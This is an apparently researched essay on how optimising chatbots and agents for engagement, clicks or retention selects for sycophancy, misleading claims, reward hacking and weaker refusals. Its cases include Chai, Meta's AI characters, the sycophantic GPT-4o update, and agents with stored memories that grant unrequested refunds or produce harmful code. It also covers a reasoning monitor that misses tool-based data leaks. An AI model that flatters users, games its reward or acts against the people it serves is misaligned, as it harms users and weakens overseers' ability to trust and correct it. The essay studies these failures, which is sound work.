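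Falsehood itself didn't seem to make replies more persuasive. Replies were more persuasive when they contained more factual claims, whether or not those claims were true. When the researchers told one Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models that make many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones.

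If that is right, selection favours long lists of claims, and errors increase as a by-product, much as floppy ears appeared when Belyaev bred foxes for tameness. Deployers could then remove false claims without losing much persuasion. But if customers buy a tent because they falsely believe it can survive a gale, the shop would lose more sales by correcting that claim.

Few of these experiments test selection by itself, and none combines a sales or engagement metric with a late-2026 frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest by testing models that were leading in early 2025, but they used political persuasion as the metric and told every model to persuade. No one in these studies gave a current assistant ordinary instructions, selected the replies most likely to sell, and counted how many were misleading.

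## What companies reported after optimising for engagement

Chai, Nextdoor and Meta have run loops like these on large numbers of real users and published the results. Chai and Nextdoor selected among outputs that a model had already written, while Meta also trained models to score well in two separate products. All four deployments raised clicks or engagement, but none of the companies reported whether the outputs became less honest.

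### Chai's choice among four replies

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used best-of-4 sampling to keep those conversations going. The drafts came from GPT-J, an early open model without the safety training that later assistants receive. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it dull. The results show how much a simple loop can change what users do, but they can't show whether alignment survives selection, because this model wasn't aligned to begin with.

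Chai trained the reward model, a version of the much smaller GPT-2, on its users' past chats. In the simplest setup, it predicted whether the user would reply. Chai also tried predicting whether the user would accept the chatbot's reply without pressing the button that generates a new one. Each reward model chose replies for a separate group of new users for 30 days, and another group got replies without any selection.

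| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user replies | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, so two measures of engagement can diverge, even apart from any question of honesty. Perhaps some replies drag out a conversation without making anyone want to come back.

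The reward model that produced the 30% rise in retention made conversations only 16.8% longer, but the abstract attributes that rise to conversations up to 70% longer. The largest gains in length came from separate tests, which usually lasted about twelve hours.

Using 8 drafts instead of 4 made conversations 6.9% longer, and using 16 made them 13.6% longer. But every draft costs money, and an added delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, so Chai stayed with 4 at the time.

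It later moved to 16. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2025, Chai's founder William Beauchamp said the app had about 1.4 million daily users. A typical session lasted 90 minutes and included about 150 messages, so the loop could choose about 150 times in one sitting what a person read.

Chai had also sped up its comparisons of whole models. It used to wait 30 days to see which version kept more users. By the time of the interview, it could show a model to 5,000 users and rank it within about three hours, and it was testing at least 100 models a week.

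Beauchamp knew that ratings could mislead. He said he could make any model 20% funnier to users by training it to swear, and wondered whether such gains were superficial. Chai had used a safety evaluation for about a month, then stopped because Beauchamp considered the problem solved. He also mentioned users who say the app helps them with depression or eating disorders. They may well be right, but people the app has harmed are probably less likely to write in.

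### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor used a reward model to choose between a subject line written by ChatGPT and the post's opening words. When Nextdoor sent ChatGPT's lines to everyone in a test group without using the reward model, visits to the site fell by 6.5% compared with using the opening words. Telling ChatGPT to take its line from the post reduced the loss to 2.8%. Adding the reward model produced a 1% gain in visits, along with 0.4% more weekly users and 1% more advertising revenue. The reward model picked the line with more clicks only about 67% of the time, so even a fairly inaccurate scorer can be useful.

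Zeng and colleagues wanted to prevent invented content and marketing language. Their prompt told ChatGPT to copy the most interesting phrase from the post word for word, or to return the first ten words if it couldn't choose one. This is a strong safeguard against false statements, because selection can't favour an invented detail if every candidate is a quotation.

Quotations can still manipulate readers. The same prompt included an instruction to write lines that arouse curiosity and a suggestion to cut a long phrase before its last part, as in "Yesterday, my son found a dog barking at ...". Every word is true, but readers have to click to find out what the dog was barking at. In another case, ChatGPT's line, "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car", drew more clicks than the post's opening, "Good morning neighbors." It told readers more about the post, but it also put somebody's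 breakup at the top of an email to the neighbourhood.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the reward model reduces the risk of clickbait, but they didn't measure clickbait, and training a model to predict clicks doesn't teach it to reject clickbait that works. They checked the reward model every day and planned to retrain it if its accuracy at predicting clicks fell by more than 10%.

They also tried choosing among more candidates. The reward model rated the best of five ChatGPT lines 42% better than a single line. With real users, the extra candidates brought no clear benefit over choosing between two. Zeng and colleagues think noise may have hidden a gain, because this test didn't share stored subject lines between groups. The 42% may also be inflated by the winner's curse, since the same model picked the winners and scored them.

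### AdLlama and the click rate

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. Advertisers choose which versions to run, and Meta's delivery system then favours the ones that perform best. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of training the tool's model to write text that gets clicks. The trained model is called AdLlama.

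The training data came from advertisers who had tested several texts with the same picture and audience. The researchers used these tests to build about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that differed only in their text, and trained a reward model to predict which ad in each pair drew more clicks per view. It was right about 57% of the time on new pairs, slightly better than chance. They then used reinforcement learning to train a version of Llama 2 Chat, one of Meta's open models, to write text that the reward model scored highly. They penalised long ads and large departures from the model's earlier behaviour.

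The A/B test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half used AdLlama, and the rest used a model trained to imitate a curated set of ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, with a p-value of 0.03. Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, so they seem to have liked its suggestions.

The researchers ran into reward hacking. After a certain amount of training, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the text became irrelevant or repetitive. They therefore used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human ratings to choose an earlier version of the model.

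That worked because anyone reading a repetitive ad can see the problem. An ad that exaggerates what a product does may still read well, and Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues don't report checking for exaggeration. Advertisers probably caught some false claims when approving ads, since they know their own products. But an advertiser who profits from an exaggeration has little reason to reject it.

Clicks were also a substitute for purchases, which the researchers say are the real goal but are too rare to provide a clear signal. They don't report whether purchases rose. A misleading ad could attract extra clicks from people who leave as soon as they see the product, and this test would have counted those clicks as a success.

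### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Meta also lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters, eight of which Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024.

For each version, Meta collected recent chats and had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. It trained reward models on those choices, then used the models to pick training examples and later to guide reinforcement learning. Meta also ran a seven-day A/B test on live users for each version after the launch. The tests measured engagement breadth, roughly the share of days on which people used the characters, and engagement depth, the total use among people who used them at all.

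Before each test, Meta also calculated a win rate, which is how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt. It did this for chats with the public ("user traffic") and for chats with staff and contractors ("internal traffic").

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate on user traffic | Win rate on internal traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
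| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

By Nie and colleagues' own figures, six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, although they say seven did. Version 8 slightly reduced breadth, and version 12 reduced depth. Some of the gains also came from new features. For example, version 9 let characters generate pictures, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a test against text-only characters.

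### The failure of version 12

Version 12 looked like the best version yet on user traffic, where the reward model scored its replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons. On internal traffic, it won only 43.7% of comparisons. When Meta tested it on live users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model toward replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They also describe a sharp increase in emoji that made replies seem formulaic, but in their appendix, 16.7% of version 12's replies contain emoji, compared with 20.2% for version 10.

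This is a Goodhart effect in a commercial product, but the true objective was engagement, which the reward model failed to track. The A/B test revealed the failure because it measured engagement directly. If version 12 had raised engagement by flattering lonely users, it would have passed the same test.

Meta responded by deciding that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally at about 60%, and that a large gap between win rates on user and internal traffic should count as a warning. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits and that their good results support the more cautious approach. But version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well.

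So the evidence for that exact number is weak. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 much more clearly, at 27 points compared with at most 11 for any other version, although one failure isn't enough to establish a rule.

The team also tried predicting whether a user would give a thumbs-up, and found that the predictions favoured flattery. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. They chose not to use the predictions directly in reinforcement learning, but kept them as an extra score for ranking possible training examples. This presumably weakens the pressure toward flattery without removing it.

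### Changes in tone

Over the 15 versions, the share of the characters' replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that sounded preachy fell from about 25% to under 18%. The characters also refused fewer harmless requests. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

Nie and colleagues treat all these changes as improvements, and many users would probably agree. But sycophantic replies also tend to be positive. A character that questions a user's plan to stop taking medication might well count as preachy, while one that encourages the plan would not. Because these measures can't distinguish warmth from flattery, they don't show whether the characters became more sycophantic.

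Nie and colleagues also argue that the process corrects itself if developers monitor it closely. For example, unnecessary refusals on internal traffic rose from 17% in version 4 to 29% in version 5, then fell back to about 17% by version 10. After version 12, the team changed its training data and annotator instructions to reduce emoji.

In these cases, people noticed a problem and fixed it. They needed to look closely, because a trait can spread even when the reward model doesn't reward it. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to the model copying the style of earlier messages in a conversation.

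Meta also had a clear reason to fix refusals and excessive emoji, because they annoy users. But fixing a habit that keeps users talking would reduce engagement. The record of these 15 versions doesn't show that the process would correct such a habit, or that anyone would notice it.

### What the companies left unmeasured

The companies varied a lot in how closely they checked their models' text.

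| Deployment | Measured on live users | Reported checks on the text | Length of the main test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chai | Conversation length, requests for new replies, retention | None | 30 days |
| Nextdoor | Visits, weekly users, advertising revenue | Rules against invented content in the prompt | Not stated |
| AdLlama | Clicks, number of ad versions | A few human ratings during training | 10 weeks |
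| CharacterFlywheel | Engagement breadth and depth | Safety screening, refusals, tone, style, obedience to instructions | 7 days per version |

None of the companies reported how honest the outputs were, whether users became dependent on the product, or how users fared in the long run. These omissions are not evidence of either harm or safety.

Meta came closest to checking. It ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but these measure what a model can answer correctly, and a character that can give the right answer may still tell a user something more pleasant. Meta also screened characters' replies for safety and had people try to provoke bad behaviour from each new version before release. Nie and colleagues don't report how often replies failed the screening.

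Seven days is also too short to learn much about dependence. Li adds that some effects fade as a model's novelty wears off, and that a model can raise its score without improving, by drawing users toward requests it already handles well. Short tests can also understate an effect. At Chai, the gain in retention kept growing throughout the 30 days.

Companies have a practical reason to prefer engagement metrics. Software records retention automatically, as Zhu and colleagues point out, while the results of symptom questionnaires become skewed as people drop out. But a company can measure sycophancy without a questionnaire by examining the chatbot's own messages, as Slingshot AI did for Ash.

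Outsiders could fill part of the gap for Chai, which published its models, its code and 50 million partial conversations. A researcher could generate four replies to each message with Chai's version of GPT-J, select the one the reward model scores highest, and count how often the selected replies flatter users or discourage them from leaving. Comparing these with unselected replies would show what the loop had favoured. Repeating the experiment with drafts from a current, aligned model would test how much of its good behaviour remains after selection by the same reward model.

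## A/B tests and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The version had done well in an A/B test. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published two accounts of its mistake and reporters later interviewed many of the people involved.

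### How the update reached users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers built the update by testing changes to the training process separately, then combining the promising ones in a single model. The changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some of its users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back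 to it daily.

HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, OpenAI had only testers' impressions to weigh against good numbers. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked fine, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

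OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it had liked it, and finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

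The previous version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back any further, because GG had brought improvements in maths, science and coding.

### What training did and what selection did

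Training made HH sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made this worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

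HH was already sycophantic when the A/B test began, so none of the above is evidence about selection. The evidence is that HH then did better with users than the other finalists, and that OpenAI trusted this result over its testers' doubts. Return visits and user preferences can therefore favour a heavily sycophantic version.

But the test doesn't show that flattery brought users back. The finalists differed in several ways, so HH might have won for another reason, such as its memory. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters reveal how large HH's lead was or how much the losing versions flattered users.

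The test was also a weaker check than it seemed, because OpenAI had just started using thumbs ratings as a training signal, and its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn them in a test too, whether or not it has become more useful. The man in the Alignment Forum example who printed his translation test on a poster had the same problem.

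OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before HH. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report, describes how the company trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses. ChatGPT collected these choices millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on them barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models and vote. Engineers kept using the choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

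### Repeated releases as evolution

Some AI researchers think A/B tests pose a broader risk, even if a company never trains on user feedback. Almost any update to a chatbot has side effects, because even one new line in a system prompt affects how the model processes every request. If the company ships only the updates that improve retention, side effects that keep users will build up over many releases, much as in the crude evolution that the optimiser view describes.

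Making a model more helpful is hard, so this process may select for easier ways to keep users. The model could agree with whatever users believe, or end every answer by offering another. It could hide its uncertainty so that users don't try a competitor, or encourage them to treat it as a companion.

The argument includes the concession that, at one bit per update, A/B tests had probably not shaped models much by late 2025. That seems right for a company that tests small changes one at a time, but in general the pressure depends on how much the candidates differ and how many the company tries.

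Suppose that candidates differ in how often they flatter users, with a standard deviation of σ percentage points, and that flattery has a correlation of ρ with measured retention. If both follow a normal distribution, shipping the candidate with the best retention raises the rate of flattery by an average of

ρ × σ × m(k),

where k is the number of candidates and m(k) is how many standard deviations the best of k random draws lies above the mean. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.16 for five and 1.87 for twenty. The table gives the rise in percentage points when ρ is 0.3. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the table also covers five releases, each starting from the previous winner.

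| Candidates per release | Similar candidates (σ = 1), one release | Similar candidates, five releases | Varied candidates (σ = 4), one release | Varied candidates, five releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

A company that compares pairs of similar versions hardly changes its model in a year. If it chose among five varied candidates instead, a model that flattered in 10% of replies would flatter in 17% by the end of the year. Making the candidates four times as varied has a bigger effect than testing ten times as many.

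HH fits the second case better. Mutations in nature are random with respect to fitness, but OpenAI had trained on users' approval, which produced at least one candidate far more flattering than usual. OpenAI then made a single decision to release it to a user base of about 500 million people a week.

The five-release figures assume that nothing counteracts the increase in flattery from each release. If developers train each new version to flatter less, the increases may not accumulate. The correlation could also be zero or negative, as it may have been when an "honest over agreeable" prompt won a retention test on the mental-health chatbot Ash. Noise in the retention figures would also weaken the correlation.

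### Harm that a short test misses

Users noticed HH's flattery within a day or two, but the A/B test missed it because OpenAI wasn't measuring flattery. It could have, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

A two-week test can't detect harms that take longer to appear, no matter how many people are in it. For example, a user may enjoy praise for a business idea in the first week and put their savings into it in the third month. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

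Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told one man, an accountant in New York, that he was living in a simulated reality. It is unclear from these cases how often ChatGPT caused the crisis and how often the crisis would have happened anyway, and OpenAI maintains that the causal question is still open.

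People in crisis are also a tiny share of users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. An A/B test with 10,000 users per version would have about seven such people in each group. Even if somebody counted them, an increase to ten or eleven with a new version could easily be chance. If all the extra people stopped using ChatGPT, retention would fall by at most 0.04 percentage points.

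People harmed by a chatbot might not stop using it, however. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be partly a symptom, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. But someone sinking into a delusion and someone getting useful help with coursework can both come back every day, and both then raise the retention figure. A bigger A/B test doesn't solve this, because it only measures more precisely how many people return.

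### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes were real, because OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of them.

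The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described one change, which was to score responses for sycophancy and use the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests, which it had not done in April, and found it 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The card doesn't specify whether the same scoring method was used in both training and testing. If it was, the model may have partly learned to avoid only the flattery that the method detects.

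In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users get what they came for. It said it still pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful.

GPT-5 then made this position harder to maintain. Many users found the model cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

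In December, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that called for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. A person who had worked on the model told the Wall Street Journal that those signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted training to keep feedback from becoming too influential.

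OpenAI made a firmer promise in January 2026, when it announced plans for advertising. It pledged to "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", according to SpaceDaily. That doesn't cover return visits, because a version can bring people back more often without making their sessions longer. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI the following month, wrote in an essay republished by DT Next that the company reportedly already optimised for daily active users, though she didn't claim to have seen this herself.

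OpenAI also still had commercial reasons to care about retention. ChatGPT had missed a target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was still struggling with subscribers who cancelled, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a fast ChatGPT model, to write fewer teasers such as "you'll never believe" at the end of its answers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* describes complaints from users who thought the teasers were meant to drive engagement. The evolutionary argument predicts this kind of habit, but no public evidence shows that A/B tests favoured it. Users are also much more likely to complain about an annoying habit than one they enjoy.

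OpenAI's release decisions in 2026 relied on online experiments in a new way. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests, but that undesirable responses about self-harm did not increase in online experiments. The online review described in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for the next model in the series, also covers mental health and emotional reliance.

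The two kinds of evidence conflicted more sharply in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers GPT-5.6 Sol, a new ChatGPT model for Plus and Pro subscribers. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of its messages complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, so the violation rate tripled. The conversations were deliberately difficult, and such violations are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI released the model. It said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses online and would investigate the disparity.

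This was a better use of online testing than in April 2025, because OpenAI looked for the harm itself as well as checking whether users liked the model. But the company still released a model whose offline results had significantly worsened, a year after promising to block launches on such evidence even when A/B tests looked good. Online tests can easily miss rare failures. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a dangerous reply about self-harm and a new version triples that rate, reviewing 100,000 conversations with each version would turn up about one such reply from the old version and three from the new, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 doesn't state how many conversations the company reviewed.

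## When the loop changes the model's memory, prompt or weights

A loop's effect stays the same over time unless its results are written back into the model's memory, prompt or weights. With write-back, each round starts from what the last round selected, so a slight preference in the metric can build up into a large change in behaviour. The GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025 came partly from training on users' ratings, which is a form of write-back.

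### How small changes build up

Suppose a model flatters users in 1% of its replies, and one round of selection doubles the odds of flattery. The odds are the share of replies that flatter divided by the share that don't, so they start at 1 to 99. Selection raises them to 2 to 99, or about 2% of replies. If the company draws new replies from the original model for every request, flattery stays at about 2% however long the loop runs. If it writes the selected replies back into the model's memory, prompt or weights, the second round starts at 2 to 99 and ends at 4 to 99, and after k rounds the odds are 2^k to 99. Flattery reaches 39% of replies after six rounds and passes half in the seventh.

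| Rounds of write-back | Trait that starts at 1% | Trait that starts at one in a million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2 in a million |
| 3 | 7.5% | 8 in a million |
| 5 | 24% | 32 in a million |
| 7 | 56% | 128 in a million |
| 10 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 51% |

A trait that starts 10,000 times rarer needs only about three times as many rounds to reach half of all replies. Rarity is a strong protection in a single round of best-of-n sampling, but with write-back it only delays the harm. The early rounds also look harmless, because a company that compared each version only with the previous one would see flattery rise by one percentage point, then two, then four.

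The effects of best-of-n sampling multiply across rounds if the model is retrained between them. Suppose the tent shop retrains its model until the model's first drafts match the replies that best-of-16 sampling used to produce. Each new draft then scores like the best of 16 old ones, so the best of 16 new drafts is equivalent to the best of 256 old ones. Four rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 65,536 drafts from the original model, a divergence of about 10 nats, although the shop never scores more than 16 drafts at a time.

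Real loops are less regular than this. A trait may raise the metric less as it spreads, for example if customers tire of flattery, and training rarely copies the winners exactly. A company can also build each new version partly from the original model's replies. If it uses half winners and half original replies, the model's rate of flattery in this example levels off at about 7%.

### Agents that store what worked

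Write-back doesn't require training. An AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out tasks, can save notes on what worked and read them before its next task. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarise its strategies in notes. They then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

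Both agents had the same weights, and the notes came from software repairs, not harmful requests. But the comparison agent had no notes, so part of the drop in refusals may come from filling the prompt with any kind of coding advice. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself brought the refusal rate back up to 66.9%.

Other cases in the study are closer to a deployer's metric. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned. Given such a record, a customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for, because past refunds had been followed by good ratings. A medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply. Leading models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the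 user or the company in more than 60% of cases when they had the record and in none when they didn't.

The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the results show that models will follow a misleading record but not how often a real deployment would produce one. In a separate simulation, an agent built up its own record over 100 customer-service conversations. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. The test was small, with ten questions every ten rounds, but it suggests that drift through memory can be abrupt.

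Shao and colleagues also let an optimiser redesign the steps that a coding agent follows, using correct code as the metric. The resulting agent wrote three solutions to each task and a final step chose one, which is close to best-of-3 sampling. The agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final step tended to pick the most detailed solution, and in one case it picked working malware over a harmless program that only printed text. This is a clear example of a selection step making a system less safe.

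### Comparing agents that learn with agents that don't

An agent might fail a safety test for reasons unrelated to what it has stored, so *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each learning agent with one that could save nothing. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the learning agent first did everyday tasks and could change its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The researchers then froze it and gave both agents tasks that tested their safety. The learning agent had received feedback on how well it completed tasks but never on how safely it behaved, much like an agent in a loop that rewards only engagement.

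In the headline result, the learning agents failed 43.9% of the final safety tests and their non-learning partners failed none. Part of that gap comes from the method, which used an automatic search to rewrite each test up to five times to find a version that the learning agent failed and its partner passed. Across all the versions tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their partners failed 833 (24%). Learning therefore made failures about a third more common, and even this may be too high because the search was designed to find tests that separated the two.

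The learning agents also completed more of the final tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%), so a deployer that measured only completion would have kept the changes. Many failures came from shortcuts that made sense in one task but became rules for all later ones. One agent built a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

Flaws like this are hard to catch from the agent's reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read the reasoning of one of the models, Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. An agent's reasoning can contain nothing suspicious even when the tool it then runs leaks data.

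### How training turns a metric into a disposition

A company can delete an agent's notes, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned in training. Training on selected outputs adjusts the weights to make those outputs more likely, even if no one tells the model what the metric was. Suppose 5% of the tent shop's drafts are misleading and these always score highest, so best-of-16 sampling delivers a misleading one 56% of the time. A model trained to reproduce the delivered replies would mislead customers 56% of the time even with the scorer off. If the shop then turned the scorer back on, almost every reply would be misleading. El and Zou's training on winning messages and Meta's repeated retraining of its AI characters are both examples of this kind of write-back.

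Selection can shift a model's behaviour even when the metric has nothing to do with pleasing users. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different selections from the same pool of about 300,000 example conversations. The first method selected the examples that the model predicted worst, the second those with the highest quality scores, and the third a varied set. The fourth also used quality scores, but penalised any selection whose mix of behaviours, such as agreement or refusal, differed from the pool's. The table shows the results when each method kept 10% of the data.

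| Selection method | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sycophantic errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Hardest to predict | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| Highest quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Most varied | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| Quality, with a penalty | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2% |

Choosing the hardest examples gave the model more practice at going along with what users believed, because examples of this behavior were 31% more common in the selection than in the pool. This is the covariance rule applied to training data. The penalty removed most of the extra sycophancy and needless refusals and barely lowered the task score.

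The study covers a single round of selection from other people's data, so it doesn't show how these shifts would compound in a model trained on its own selected outputs. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper's overall drift score is supposed to measure change in units of the random variation between training runs, and the largest score in the 10% experiment, 0.42, would be smaller than that variation. The separate rates in the table are easier to interpret, but the main results give a margin of error only for the task scores.

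### Why some traits spread further than others

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection over many small updates. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, Soubki and colleagues found that traits not included in the reward followed the covariance rule here too.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait spread. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. For example, working out what the scorer likes and supplying it can earn reward in conversations about both tents and travel insurance, so every part of the training reinforces it, whereas a trick for selling tents earns no reward when the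 subject is travel insurance.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In it, reward-seeking that starts out extremely rare can still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. A company that trains one model on the metrics of many products might therefore get a model that aims at metrics in general, though nobody has shown this for commercial metrics.

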